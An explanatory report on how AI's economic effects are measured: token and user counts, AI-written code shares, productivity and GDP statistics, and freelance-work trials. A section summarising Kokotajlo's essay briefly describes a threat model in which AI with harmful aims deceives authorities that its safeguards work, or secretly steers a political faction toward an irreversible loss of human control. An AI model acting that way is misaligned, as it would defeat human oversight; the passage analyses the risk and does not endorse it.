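| Tokens read per task | 12,000 | 30,000 | 8,000 |
| Tokens of reasoning per task | 3,000 | 24,000 | 3,000 |
| Tokens in the answer | 5,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Total per task | 20,000 | 60,000 | 15,000 |
| Finished tasks | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Tokens used by the firm | 20 million | 60 million | 30 million |

In year 2 the firm uses three times as many tokens but finishes no more tasks than in year 1. The extra reasoning may have led to better fixes, but the token total would be the same either way. In year 3 the firm switches to a more efficient model, and its token total halves while the number of finished tasks doubles.

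### Weekly and monthly users

OpenAI counts weekly users of ChatGPT. That number rose from 100 million in 2023 to a reported 1.2 billion in September 2026. Google counts monthly users of its Gemini app, which rose from 650 million to more than 1 billion in the year to October 2026. The two figures aren't comparable, because someone who opens an app once a month counts in every monthly total but only about one weekly total in four.

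An active user is usually anyone who used the product at least once in the period. Evans calls weekly users a weak measure, since a product that someone uses only once a week isn't changing their life. Daily users would be more informative. Pichai said in July that Gemini's daily users had tripled in a year, but Rijo notes that Alphabet's October results gave no figure for daily use.

A user count also doesn't show which model people use. From 9 October, Google limited free Gemini accounts to Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three models previously available to them, and those users still count towards the billion.

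Counting prompts can give a different result. Rijo cites estimates from the research firm Comscore that ChatGPT's share of American prompts to seven AI assistants fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore didn't disclose how many people it tracked, so the exact shares are uncertain. User counts will saturate, as benchmarks do. ChatGPT's user count has grown 12-fold since 2023, and another 12-fold rise would take it past the world's population.

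### The share of code written by AI

In October 2024 Google said that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. That share has since reached 75%. Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. Financial Express, citing the company's filing, reported that Claude was writing more than 90% of contributions to Anthropic's codebase by September.

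These percentages depend on what counts as AI-written. Suppose AI wrote 80 of the 100 lines in a finished piece of code, and an engineer edited 20 of those and wrote the other 20. The AI share is 60% if only unedited lines count, 80% if edited lines count too, and 100% if the company counts whole contributions in which AI took part. Anthropic's two figures may differ in this way, because "merged code" and "contributions" aren't necessarily the same unit.

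Even with a fixed definition, the share of code written by AI doesn't show how much more a company produces. A rise from 80% to 90% could mean that engineers typed half as many lines and the total stayed the same, or that they typed as many as before and the total doubled.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, made an outside estimate that doesn't depend on the companies' definitions. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-generated functions in the programming language Python, then ran it on more than 30 million contributions by 160,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They estimate that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States, and that this raised quarterly output by only 3.6%, so AI can write a large share of code with only a small gain in output. The first version of the study dates from June 2025, before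 the latest coding agents, and it covers only public code.

In October 2026 Pichai also said that teams working on Chrome, Ads and Search had used Google's new Gemini 4 Argon model to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. These gains would be more valuable than a higher share of AI-written code, but they are hard to assess without knowing how the teams counted code and errors.

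### When employers reward token use

Some large employers began to treat token use as a sign of productivity. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked the company's more than 85,000 staff by tokens used and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and that the top user averaged 281 billion. If that was the top user's total for the 30 days, it comes to an average of more than 100,000 tokens a second, of which a person could have checked only a tiny fraction.

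Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software developers, relays accounts that people at the top of the leaderboard produced throwaway work. One developer linked some outages to careless AI-generated code. These anecdotes don't show how much of the 60 trillion tokens was wasted. *The Pulse* estimates that the tokens would have cost $900 million at list prices, or perhaps somewhat over $100 million with a bulk discount.

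Amazon had a similar problem. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, says staff reportedly ran an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard, even though Amazon had told them that token use wouldn't affect their performance reviews. Several worried that managers were watching their use anyway.

Ranking engineers by token use is subject to both the causal and the adversarial forms of Goodhart's law. Using more tokens doesn't make an engineer productive, even though productive engineers may use many of them. Engineers can also raise their rank by leaving an agent running overnight to use up tokens.

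There is still a case for rewarding use, at least for a while. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that most people won't change how they work without an incentive, though he thought Amazon's version was unhealthy. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. That may be true, but a large company's best engineer is a poor guide to what the others would do with the same budget. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 didn't use at least $250,000 worth of tokens.

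The employers have since retreated. The Meta employee took the leaderboard down in April, two days after the press reported on it. An Amazon senior vice-president told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", according to Fortune (2026). Amazon later issued guidelines saying that usage is not the goal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*. Fortune also reports that Uber used up its AI budget for 2026 in about four months.

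In September, Meta told its engineers that it would not use token counts to evaluate their impact. *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that new review guidelines also dropped "usage of AI" as a criterion. Meta called this a clarification and said it had always judged people by their contributions, which some employees disputed.

### From more code to more software

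If tokens are a poor target, a company can reward output instead. One software company tried this in June 2025, when its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer proposes, which colleagues merge into the shared code if they accept it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses one company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The 564 developers with at least three active months averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

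To estimate how much of the doubling was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using it. They subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. Their main estimate is that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 by April 2026. The rest of the doubling came from changes that affected the whole company, some of which AI may also have caused.

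The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods gave average estimates of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The company had many new projects and no limit on AI spending, so He and colleagues treat their results as closer to an upper bound than an industry average. In code projects created before 2022, the gain was about 12% and could have been due to chance.

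The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller ones. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The quality measures are harder to interpret. The share of pull requests that developers later reversed fell slightly, and the share that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat. But the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end, AI tools reviewed about 84% of pull requests. Because the review process changed, the merge rate is weaker evidence of quality, and the reversal rate doesn't include faults that nobody has noticed yet.

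Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a paper from May 2026, follow the work further, to releases and app users. They studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier. Choosing the comparison group from the previous year avoids people who were already using AI privately. These are the estimated effects of adopting three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own:

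| What developers produced | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Anyone who measured lines of code would conclude that AI had transformed these developers' output, whereas releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by bottlenecks, since people still have to review code and prepare releases. They model each stage with a formula that combines AI-assisted output X with human effort H. A simplified version with equal weights is

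Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, so ρ is −3. If X and H both start at 1, so does Y. If X then rises to 2.8 while H stays the same, Y rises only to 1.24. Even unlimited X can't raise Y above 1.26. The equal weights are invented, but any weights with this σ produce a ceiling. The ceiling rises only if people do more of the later work or AI takes it over.

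Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. New apps have become more common overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them, and the data can't distinguish between the two. The study also leaves out software that companies build for themselves, where much of the benefit could be. Developers chose to adopt the AI tools, and some may have done so just as they were starting a busy project. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI, but that doesn't replace the controlled trials that some researchers have run.

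The two studies are reasonably consistent. Pull requests come partway through the process of producing software, so a doubling of them is evidence of more activity but doesn't imply twice as much finished software.

### Friar's "useful intelligence per dollar"

In July 2026 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, proposed a measure for customers who doubt that their AI bills are worth paying. She calls it "useful intelligence per dollar". Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* lists its four questions, which companies could try to answer as follows:

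1. Is AI completing work that matters? A company could count resolved complaints or reviewed contracts. It would need to define success in advance, for instance as a complaint that the customer doesn't reopen within two weeks.
2. What does each successful task cost? The company adds up AI fees, retries and the time people spend on review, then divides the total by the number of successful tasks.
3. How often does AI get the work right? The company can record corrections and cases that staff had to take over. It should also have people check a random sample, because corrections also fall when reviewers look less carefully.
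4. Does each dollar produce more value as use grows? For this, the company has to compare additional spending with additional successful tasks.

The second question can favour either an expensive or a cheap model. In this invented example, a company gives each model 100 tasks, spends $5 on reviewing every answer, and has staff fix the failures:

| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| AI fee per task | $0.20 | $2.00 |
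| Correct answers | 70 | 95 |
| AI fees and review | $520 | $700 |
| Total if each failure costs $40 to fix | $1,720 | $900 |
| Total if each failure costs $5 to fix | $670 | $725 |

The model with fees ten times as high is the better buy when mistakes cost a lot to fix, as OpenAI argues about its own models, but the cheaper model is better when they cost little. This supports the practice of executives who told Axios that they increasingly send everyday tasks to the cheapest adequate model and use the best models only for the hardest work.

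Friar's fourth question is less useful because returns can fall while extra spending is still worthwhile. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold, so the average cost per pull request went from about $1.60 to $19, and each additional one cost about $45. The $45 figure is rough because it leaves out a second AI tool and attributes all the growth to Claude Code. By Friar's measure, the company was doing worse, but $45 could still be a bargain if the same change would take an engineer several hours.

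OpenAI has an interest in how customers measure value. Its models are among the most expensive, as Axios points out, and a measure based on finished work makes a high price per token easier to defend. The measure is still clearly better than counting tokens. The customer also holds most of the data, so it can choose the tasks and check the results without relying on OpenAI. But the figures would be hard to compare across companies, because a resolved complaint at a bank and a reviewed contract at a law firm have no common unit.

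## Government statistics: firms' use of AI, productivity and GDP

Unlike companies that report their own usage figures, government statisticians publish on a fixed schedule and gain nothing if AI looks successful. They count how many firms use AI. They also measure productivity, or output per hour of work, and GDP growth, but neither is a direct count of AI use.

### How many firms use AI

In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to within six months. The survey covers only employers outside farming, so it excludes freelancers without staff.

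Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". It then began asking whether the firm used AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used AI only to write job adverts could reasonably have answered no to the old question, but should answer yes to the new one.

| Date | Question | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% |
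| Late 2025 | Producing goods or services | about 10% |
| From November 2025 | Any business function | about 18% |
| July 2026 | Any business function | 22% |

Measured AI use rose almost sixfold over the whole series, from 3.7% to 22%, but about 8 of those 18 percentage points appeared when the question's wording changed. Multiplying the growth under each wording gives a better estimate of about 3.3-fold, since use rose 2.7-fold under the old wording and 1.22-fold under the new one. This assumes that the old question always missed the same proportion of users. If it always missed the same 8 percentage points instead, use rose only about 1.9-fold.

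The change also hides a possible slowdown in growth. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that AI use grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. A rise from 18% to 22% in eight months is equivalent to growth of about 35% a year.

The share of firms using AI is a poor guide to the share of the economy using it, because the survey gives a café with four employees as much weight as a bank with 40,000. In August 2026, *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* reported that about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), found that the 18% of firms using AI around the end of 2025 accounted for 32% of employment.

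Individual workers report even more use. Allen cites a survey in which about 41% of people said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. The two surveys cover somewhat different groups of workers, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Some people probably use AI at firms whose managers reported no use.

A yes-or-no question also can't show how extensively a firm uses AI. A law firm where one partner drafted a letter with a chatbot counts the same as an insurer that has automated half its claims handling. If both doubled their use next year, the survey result wouldn't change. The Census data therefore measure only how widely AI has spread among firms, and a better model would affect them only if it led another firm to start using AI.

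The survey is useful for short-term forecasts. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve found that actual use matched this by the end of June. Earlier forecasts were less accurate. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper reported by TechInformed. The paper also found that early adopters' reasons for using AI didn't consistently match what later happened in their industries, so a firm's plan to use AI is better evidence of use than of any benefit.

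### How AI reaches productivity statistics

Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked, with output adjusted for changes in prices. Whether AI raises it depends on what firms do with the time they save. Suppose an accounting firm prepares 5,000 tax returns a year at $400 each and its staff work 20,000 hours, so it produces $100 per hour. AI then cuts the time per return by a fifth. Several things could happen:

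- The firm prepares 6,250 returns in the same hours. Output per hour rises to $125.
- It prepares 5,000 returns in 16,000 hours. Output per hour again rises to $125.
- It prepares 6,250 returns but competition cuts the price to $320. Revenue per hour stays at $100, and measured productivity rises only if the statisticians' price index picks up the lower price.
- Staff spend the saved time checking each return more carefully. Measured productivity stays the same unless statisticians adjust for the better quality.
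- Staff finish early but report the same hours. Measured productivity doesn't change.

National figures combine these cases with everything else that affects output and hours. The latest figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) are strong. In the third quarter of 2026, productivity outside farming rose at an annualised rate of 3.6%, with output up 3.7% and hours up only 0.1%, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates vary a lot, so longer periods are more informative. The figures for 2024 and 2025 are revised values from Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*.

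| Period | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since late 2019 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the previous business cycle, but the timing doesn't fit AI very well as the cause. In recent years, growth was fastest in 2024, when about 6% of firms used AI to produce goods or services, and it then slowed while AI use spread. AI could still have helped in 2025 and 2026 if something else was holding productivity back, but economy-wide totals can't show whether that happened.

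Economists haven't settled on how much of the growth in productivity is due to AI. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the jobs website, sees signs of a structural shift because output has grown faster than hours worked for two years. It lists efficiency gains and better allocation of workers among the possible causes. In a November 2026 Reuters report, *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*, Mutikani writes that economists and policymakers are "hoping" AI spending will bring significant productivity gains, and the evidence doesn't yet support a stronger claim.

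Revisions add to the uncertainty. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first put productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4%, and the agency later raised it to 2.1%. Earlier in the year, it lowered its count of hours worked for six quarters in a row while output stayed the same, so productivity rose. Together with one new quarter of data, this lifted average growth since late 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year.

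### Acemoglu's calculation

An alternative is to start from individual tasks and work up to the whole economy. The best-known attempt is *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He relied on a standard result called Hulten's theorem. For small improvements, it gives

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving in those tasks

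Acemoglu estimated the gain over ten years as follows:

1. About 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value, are exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do them or help people do them much faster.
2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of these within ten years. That leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. Experiments with writers and customer-support staff suggest that AI saves about 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so total costs fall by 14.4%.
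4. The gain is 4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66% over the whole decade, or about 0.07% a year.

Acemoglu's 0.66% estimate is a gain in total factor productivity, which excludes growth that comes from adding machines and buildings. He thought even this was probably too high, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and judge. After adjusting for harder tasks, he lowered it to about 0.53%.

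The multiplication is hard to fault, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which asked where it would pay to replace people's visual checks with a custom-built system. General-purpose language models cost far less to adapt to a new task, and their price has fallen about 13-fold a year by Roodman's estimate. The list of exposed tasks dates from 2023, before AI agents could do hours of programming on their own. This table changes one input at a time, using invented values:

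| Assumption | Tasks affected | Cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| AI pays off in all exposed tasks | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| It also saves half the labour cost | 20% | 26.7% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Half of all tasks are also exposed | 50% | 26.7% | 13.3% | 1.3% |

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel made a similar point in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024). They used Acemoglu's framework with their own reading of the evidence and estimated a median gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times his estimate.

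The formula also leaves out new products and discoveries. Acemoglu considered this a small omission because he didn't expect AI to transform science within ten years, but it would be a large one if AI sped up research across many fields.

Later data support Acemoglu's estimate of the cost saving better than his estimate of the share of tasks where AI pays off. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools raised developers' software releases by 30%. If the developers worked the same hours, the time per release fell by 23%, close to Acemoglu's 27%. But his estimate of the share of tasks looks too low. A gain of 0.66% is worth about $200 billion a year in an economy of roughly $30 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had combined annualised revenue of about $121 billion worldwide by September 2026, and their customers presumably expect to gain more than they pay. Some of that revenue comes from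 consumers and from firms that are still experimenting, so the comparison is only suggestive.

National productivity figures can't establish how much AI adds to productivity growth. Acemoglu predicts that it will add about 0.07 percentage points a year, but the revision that included a new count of hours worked changed average annual growth since 2019 by 0.2 points. If he is right, AI's effect will be too small to detect in the national figures. Even a gain of 0.5 points a year would take several years to distinguish from the effects of other causes.

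### Free services and the productivity J-curve

GDP is the value of the final goods and services a country produces in a period, measured mostly at the prices buyers pay. Free services therefore add little to it. If a tenant used to pay $200 for help with a letter to her landlord and now gets equally good help from a free chatbot, she is better off, but GDP falls by $200 unless she spends the money on something else.

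Falling prices create a similar problem, because customers can get far more work from AI without spending more. To record the extra work, statisticians need a price index that adjusts for its quality, but Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) notes that AI doesn't have its own category in the statistics.

In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) tried to construct the missing series. They estimate that American AI production, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025. Better algorithms contributed most to this growth, alongside more data centres and more efficient chips. They put the sector's size in ordinary dollars at about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1% of the economy.

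The 2,000% figure shows how much a dollar-based measure can miss, but it doesn't measure benefit. Improvements in the model don't make a chatbot's dinner recipe 21 times as useful to the person who asked for it. Businesses also buy much of this output as an input to their own products. When a bank buys an AI service, GDP includes it only through the value of the bank's products, so the gain depends on how the bank uses the service.

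AI's effect can also arrive late. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that a major new technology requires firms to retrain staff, redesign processes and develop new products. Statisticians count the hours spent on this work but don't record most of the valuable assets it creates as investment. Measured productivity therefore dips or lags at first and later rises faster than actual productivity, which gives the curve its J shape.

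In a hypothetical example, a firm's staff work 100,000 hours a year. In year 1, they spend 10,000 of those hours reorganising the firm around AI.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $10.0 million | $9.0 million | $11.5 million |
| Value of the reorganisation | $0 | $1.0 million | $0 |
| Measured output per hour | $100 | $90 | $115 |
| Output per hour with the reorganisation included | $100 | $100 | $115 |

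In the statistics, productivity fell by 10% and then rose by 28%. With the reorganisation included, it was flat and then rose by 15%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that, with unrecorded investment connected with computers and software included, the level of US productivity in 2017 was almost 16% higher than the official figure.

The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI after a few years of weak productivity growth. But people can also use it to excuse almost any disappointing result, because aggregate statistics look the same whether firms are building invisible assets or wasting money. To tell the difference, researchers need records of what firms spent on training and reorganisation, and evidence that the firms that spent more did better later. American productivity is growing faster than it did before 2020, so the theory isn't currently needed to explain a slump.

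### Imported chips and the missing value of their design

Firms' spending on data centres affects GDP long before the AI inside them is used. By early 2026, some economists credited technology companies' AI spending with half or more of US GDP growth in 2025, while others thought it had contributed very little (Ovide, 2026, *Economists debate AI’s impact on US GDP growth*).

Much of the disagreement is about imports. GDP counts domestic production, so statisticians add up spending and exports, then subtract imports. Suppose GDP grows by $600 billion in a year when spending on AI equipment rises by $300 billion, of which $270 billion goes on imports. An economist who looks only at spending would attribute half of the growth to AI. Subtracting the imports leaves $30 billion, or 5% of the growth, which is closer to what GDP is supposed to measure.

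Even the second method has an error, according to Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026). Nvidia designs its AI chips in the United States, pays foreign contractors such as Taiwan's TSMC to make them, and sells them to foreign companies that build them into servers and sell the servers to American data centres. In Epoch's simplified example, Nvidia pays $10,000 to have a chip made and sells it for $40,000, and the data centre pays $50,000 for the chip once it is part of a server.

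| | What should appear in GDP | What does appear |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the American data centre | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports, for Nvidia's design work | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Total | +$30,000 | $0 |

The import price includes Nvidia's $30,000, so the statisticians subtract that amount. They never add it as an export, because the chip was already abroad when Nvidia sold it and no foreign company paid for the design separately. This problem mostly doesn't arise with foreign-made iPhones sold in the United States, because Apple adds its markup after the phone enters the country, and only the lower price it paid the manufacturer counts as an import.

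US GDP omits Nvidia's markup on goods made in Taiwan and sold without entering the US. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis told Epoch that customs records don't capture these sales because the goods don't cross the US border. Taiwan's accounts correctly exclude the markup too, so it is also missing from the world total. Epoch estimates that the omission lowered measured US growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the year to mid-2026. Nobody can observe the missing transactions directly, so Epoch used Nvidia's American operating profit as a stand-in.

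Total income should in principle equal total spending, so a measure based on income, which includes Nvidia's profits, offers a partial check. But this measure was 0.9% lower than GDP in the first quarter of 2026 because it has other gaps, such as income that people don't report to the tax authorities. The 0.3-point error is therefore within the normal range of error for the accounts, though unusually large for a single company.

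The error affects growth only while Nvidia's share of the economy is changing. If its profits levelled off, measured GDP would still be too low, but its growth rate would be about right. Epoch calculates that the error could reach almost 2 percentage points a year by the end of 2028 if profits keep growing exponentially, though they could easily grow more slowly. International guidelines from 2025 recommend counting such sales as exports, but the United States took five years to adopt the previous guidelines.

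Correcting the error would properly credit Nvidia's engineers, but it wouldn't show whether AI makes its users more productive. A data centre adds to GDP when a company builds it, even if nobody wants what it produces, so recent growth is hard to interpret. In November 2026 the BEA raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, the fastest in three years. Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) attributes the change to higher consumer spending and business investment, mostly related to AI. This is evidence of an AI investment boom, which could continue for some time on expectations alone.

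### Accelerating growth as a test

Some researchers define advanced AI partly by its effect on economic growth. Ajeya Cotra has defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable, which would raise growth from roughly 3% a year today to about 30%. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, used growth to distinguish a slow transition to powerful AI from a fast one. In a slow transition, world output doubles over four years (about 19% a year) before it first doubles in a single year. Nadella's test is similar but sets a lower threshold of 10%.

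Broad economic growth has advantages as a test of AI progress, because a company can't produce it by tuning a model to a benchmark and success in programming alone isn't enough. To sustain growth of even 10%, AI would have to help with construction, transport, health care and many other kinds of work.

The economist William Nordhaus looked for earlier signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). His "singularity" is a point after which computing makes growth accelerate sharply. The crucial quantity is how easily computing can replace other inputs, the same σ as in Demirer and colleagues' model of programming. A simplified version for a whole economy is

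Y = (0.1 × C^ρ + 0.9 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output, C is computing and L is everything else. All three start at 1, and L stays there:

| Computing | Output if σ = 2 | Computing's share of income | Output if σ = 0.5 | Computing's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10% | 1.0 | 10% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 26% | 1.10 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 16.5 | 78% | 1.11 | 0.01% |

If computers can easily replace other inputs, output keeps rising and a growing share of income goes to the owners of computers. If they can't, output soon reaches a limit set by the work that computers can't do. Nordhaus therefore tested whether productivity growth was speeding up, whether capital's share of income was rising, and whether computers and software made up a growing share of capital. Most of the tests were negative, and he concluded that a singularity wasn't near.

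Nordhaus's data predate the AI boom, and some of his indicators have changed since. Labour's share of output in the American business sector fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to The Tribune. Investment in computing equipment has nearly tripled since 2023, to about $400 billion a year by Epoch's figures. In Nordhaus's model, both changes are signs of accelerating growth. But labour's share can fall for other reasons, such as weaker competition between firms. Productivity growth, the measure closest to what people mean by accelerating growth, has slowed since 2024, so that test still shows no acceleration.

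### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that waiting for growth to accelerate could be a dangerous mistake. His essay is about what he calls the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Faster growth and a point of no return would both be effects of more capable AI, but they might require different capabilities and take different amounts of time, so growth might not come first.

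Kokotajlo gives several reasons why it might come second:

- Cost. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to do a large share of jobs more cheaply than people. A single system that costs $1 million a day couldn't do that, but it could still be worth the money as the secret strategist of a political faction.
- Speed. New products need design, testing and factories, and established companies resist competitors. Political and military changes can be quicker. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.
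- Secrecy. Rival governments might keep their best AI for themselves, so that it never reaches the market.
- A low bar for losing control. An AI with harmful aims wouldn't need an army if it could persuade the authorities that its safeguards worked and that its critics were paranoid.

Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world economic growth didn't really pick up until about 1850. People outside Europe who watched only world output would have noticed Europe's rise more than a century too late. He warns against relying heavily on this analogy, and it is loose, since European conquest took centuries and had many causes besides technology.

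Kokotajlo says that a point of no return could come before faster growth, at the same time or years later. He claims that GDP is only loosely connected to the danger, and he needs only a few plausible scenarios to support that. His argument is a convincing objection to treating normal growth as reassurance, but it doesn't count against using growth to test whether AI has transformed the economy.

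Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* considers three objections. The first is that every measure is imperfect and GDP is at least concrete. He replies that he would rather define the right thing vaguely than settle for a precise definition of something else. That is reasonable for theory, but a government that wants to act on a warning sign needs one that people can observe and agree on. In the discussion of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he also accepted that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world GDP, because growth would presumably accelerate there first.

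The second objection is that profitable uses of AI should appear before anything catastrophic, so their absence would be evidence that powerful AI is far off. Kokotajlo largely agrees, and calls the market value of leading AI companies a significantly better proxy than world output. In late 2026, Anthropic's market value passed $2 trillion on its first day of trading, while American productivity had grown by an unremarkable 2.1% over the previous year. Share prices respond immediately to expectations, so they give an earlier signal, but those expectations can be wrong.

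The third objection is that AI has many more ways to be useful than to cause a catastrophe, so growth should speed up at least somewhat before one. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth might require AI to automate 30% of the tasks people do, a figure he makes clear is a guess, and that such AI might already be capable of something irreversible. If much less automation is enough to raise growth noticeably, or if firms adopt AI quickly, GDP could still give some warning.

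## Trials that test AI on paid work

Trials can separate AI's effect from other changes in the economy on a small scale, which GDP and productivity figures can't do. In some trials, researchers give AI systems jobs that professionals have already done and compare the results. The tasks are fixed, as in a benchmark, but they and the standard of quality come from real work. In other trials, researchers give AI to workers and measure how much faster they finish.

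### Freelance projects: the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete whole freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, developed it (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). Its 240 projects came from 358 verified freelancers and were worth about $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The average project was worth about $600.

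An AI agent gets a client's brief and files for a freelance project, and human evaluators compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. One client wanted a 3D model and photorealistic pictures of a new version of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Others wanted animated advertisements, floor plans, data analysis or web apps.

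When the test launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 38 (15.8%), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. If the projects were a random sample of such work, Fable 5's true success rate would probably be between about 12% and 21%.

The rise came partly from better models and partly from stronger software around the newer agents, including a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, because its tokens cost more. The index doesn't yet show whether hiring an agent would pay. An agent that succeeds on 15.8% of $600 projects earns back its fees only if they average less than about $95 per attempt, not counting the client's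 time spent rejecting the other 84%.

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge. It tuned the judge to match human verdicts on four older models, then applied it to two new ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while human graders passed 6.25% and 8.3%, respectively. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, alongside a crude 3D model that didn't match. A judge has to open the 3D model in design software to notice this, and current agents use such software badly. The AI judge still ranked the AI models almost correctly, so it may be good enough to compare them but not to estimate how much work they can do.

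### Single tasks: GDPval

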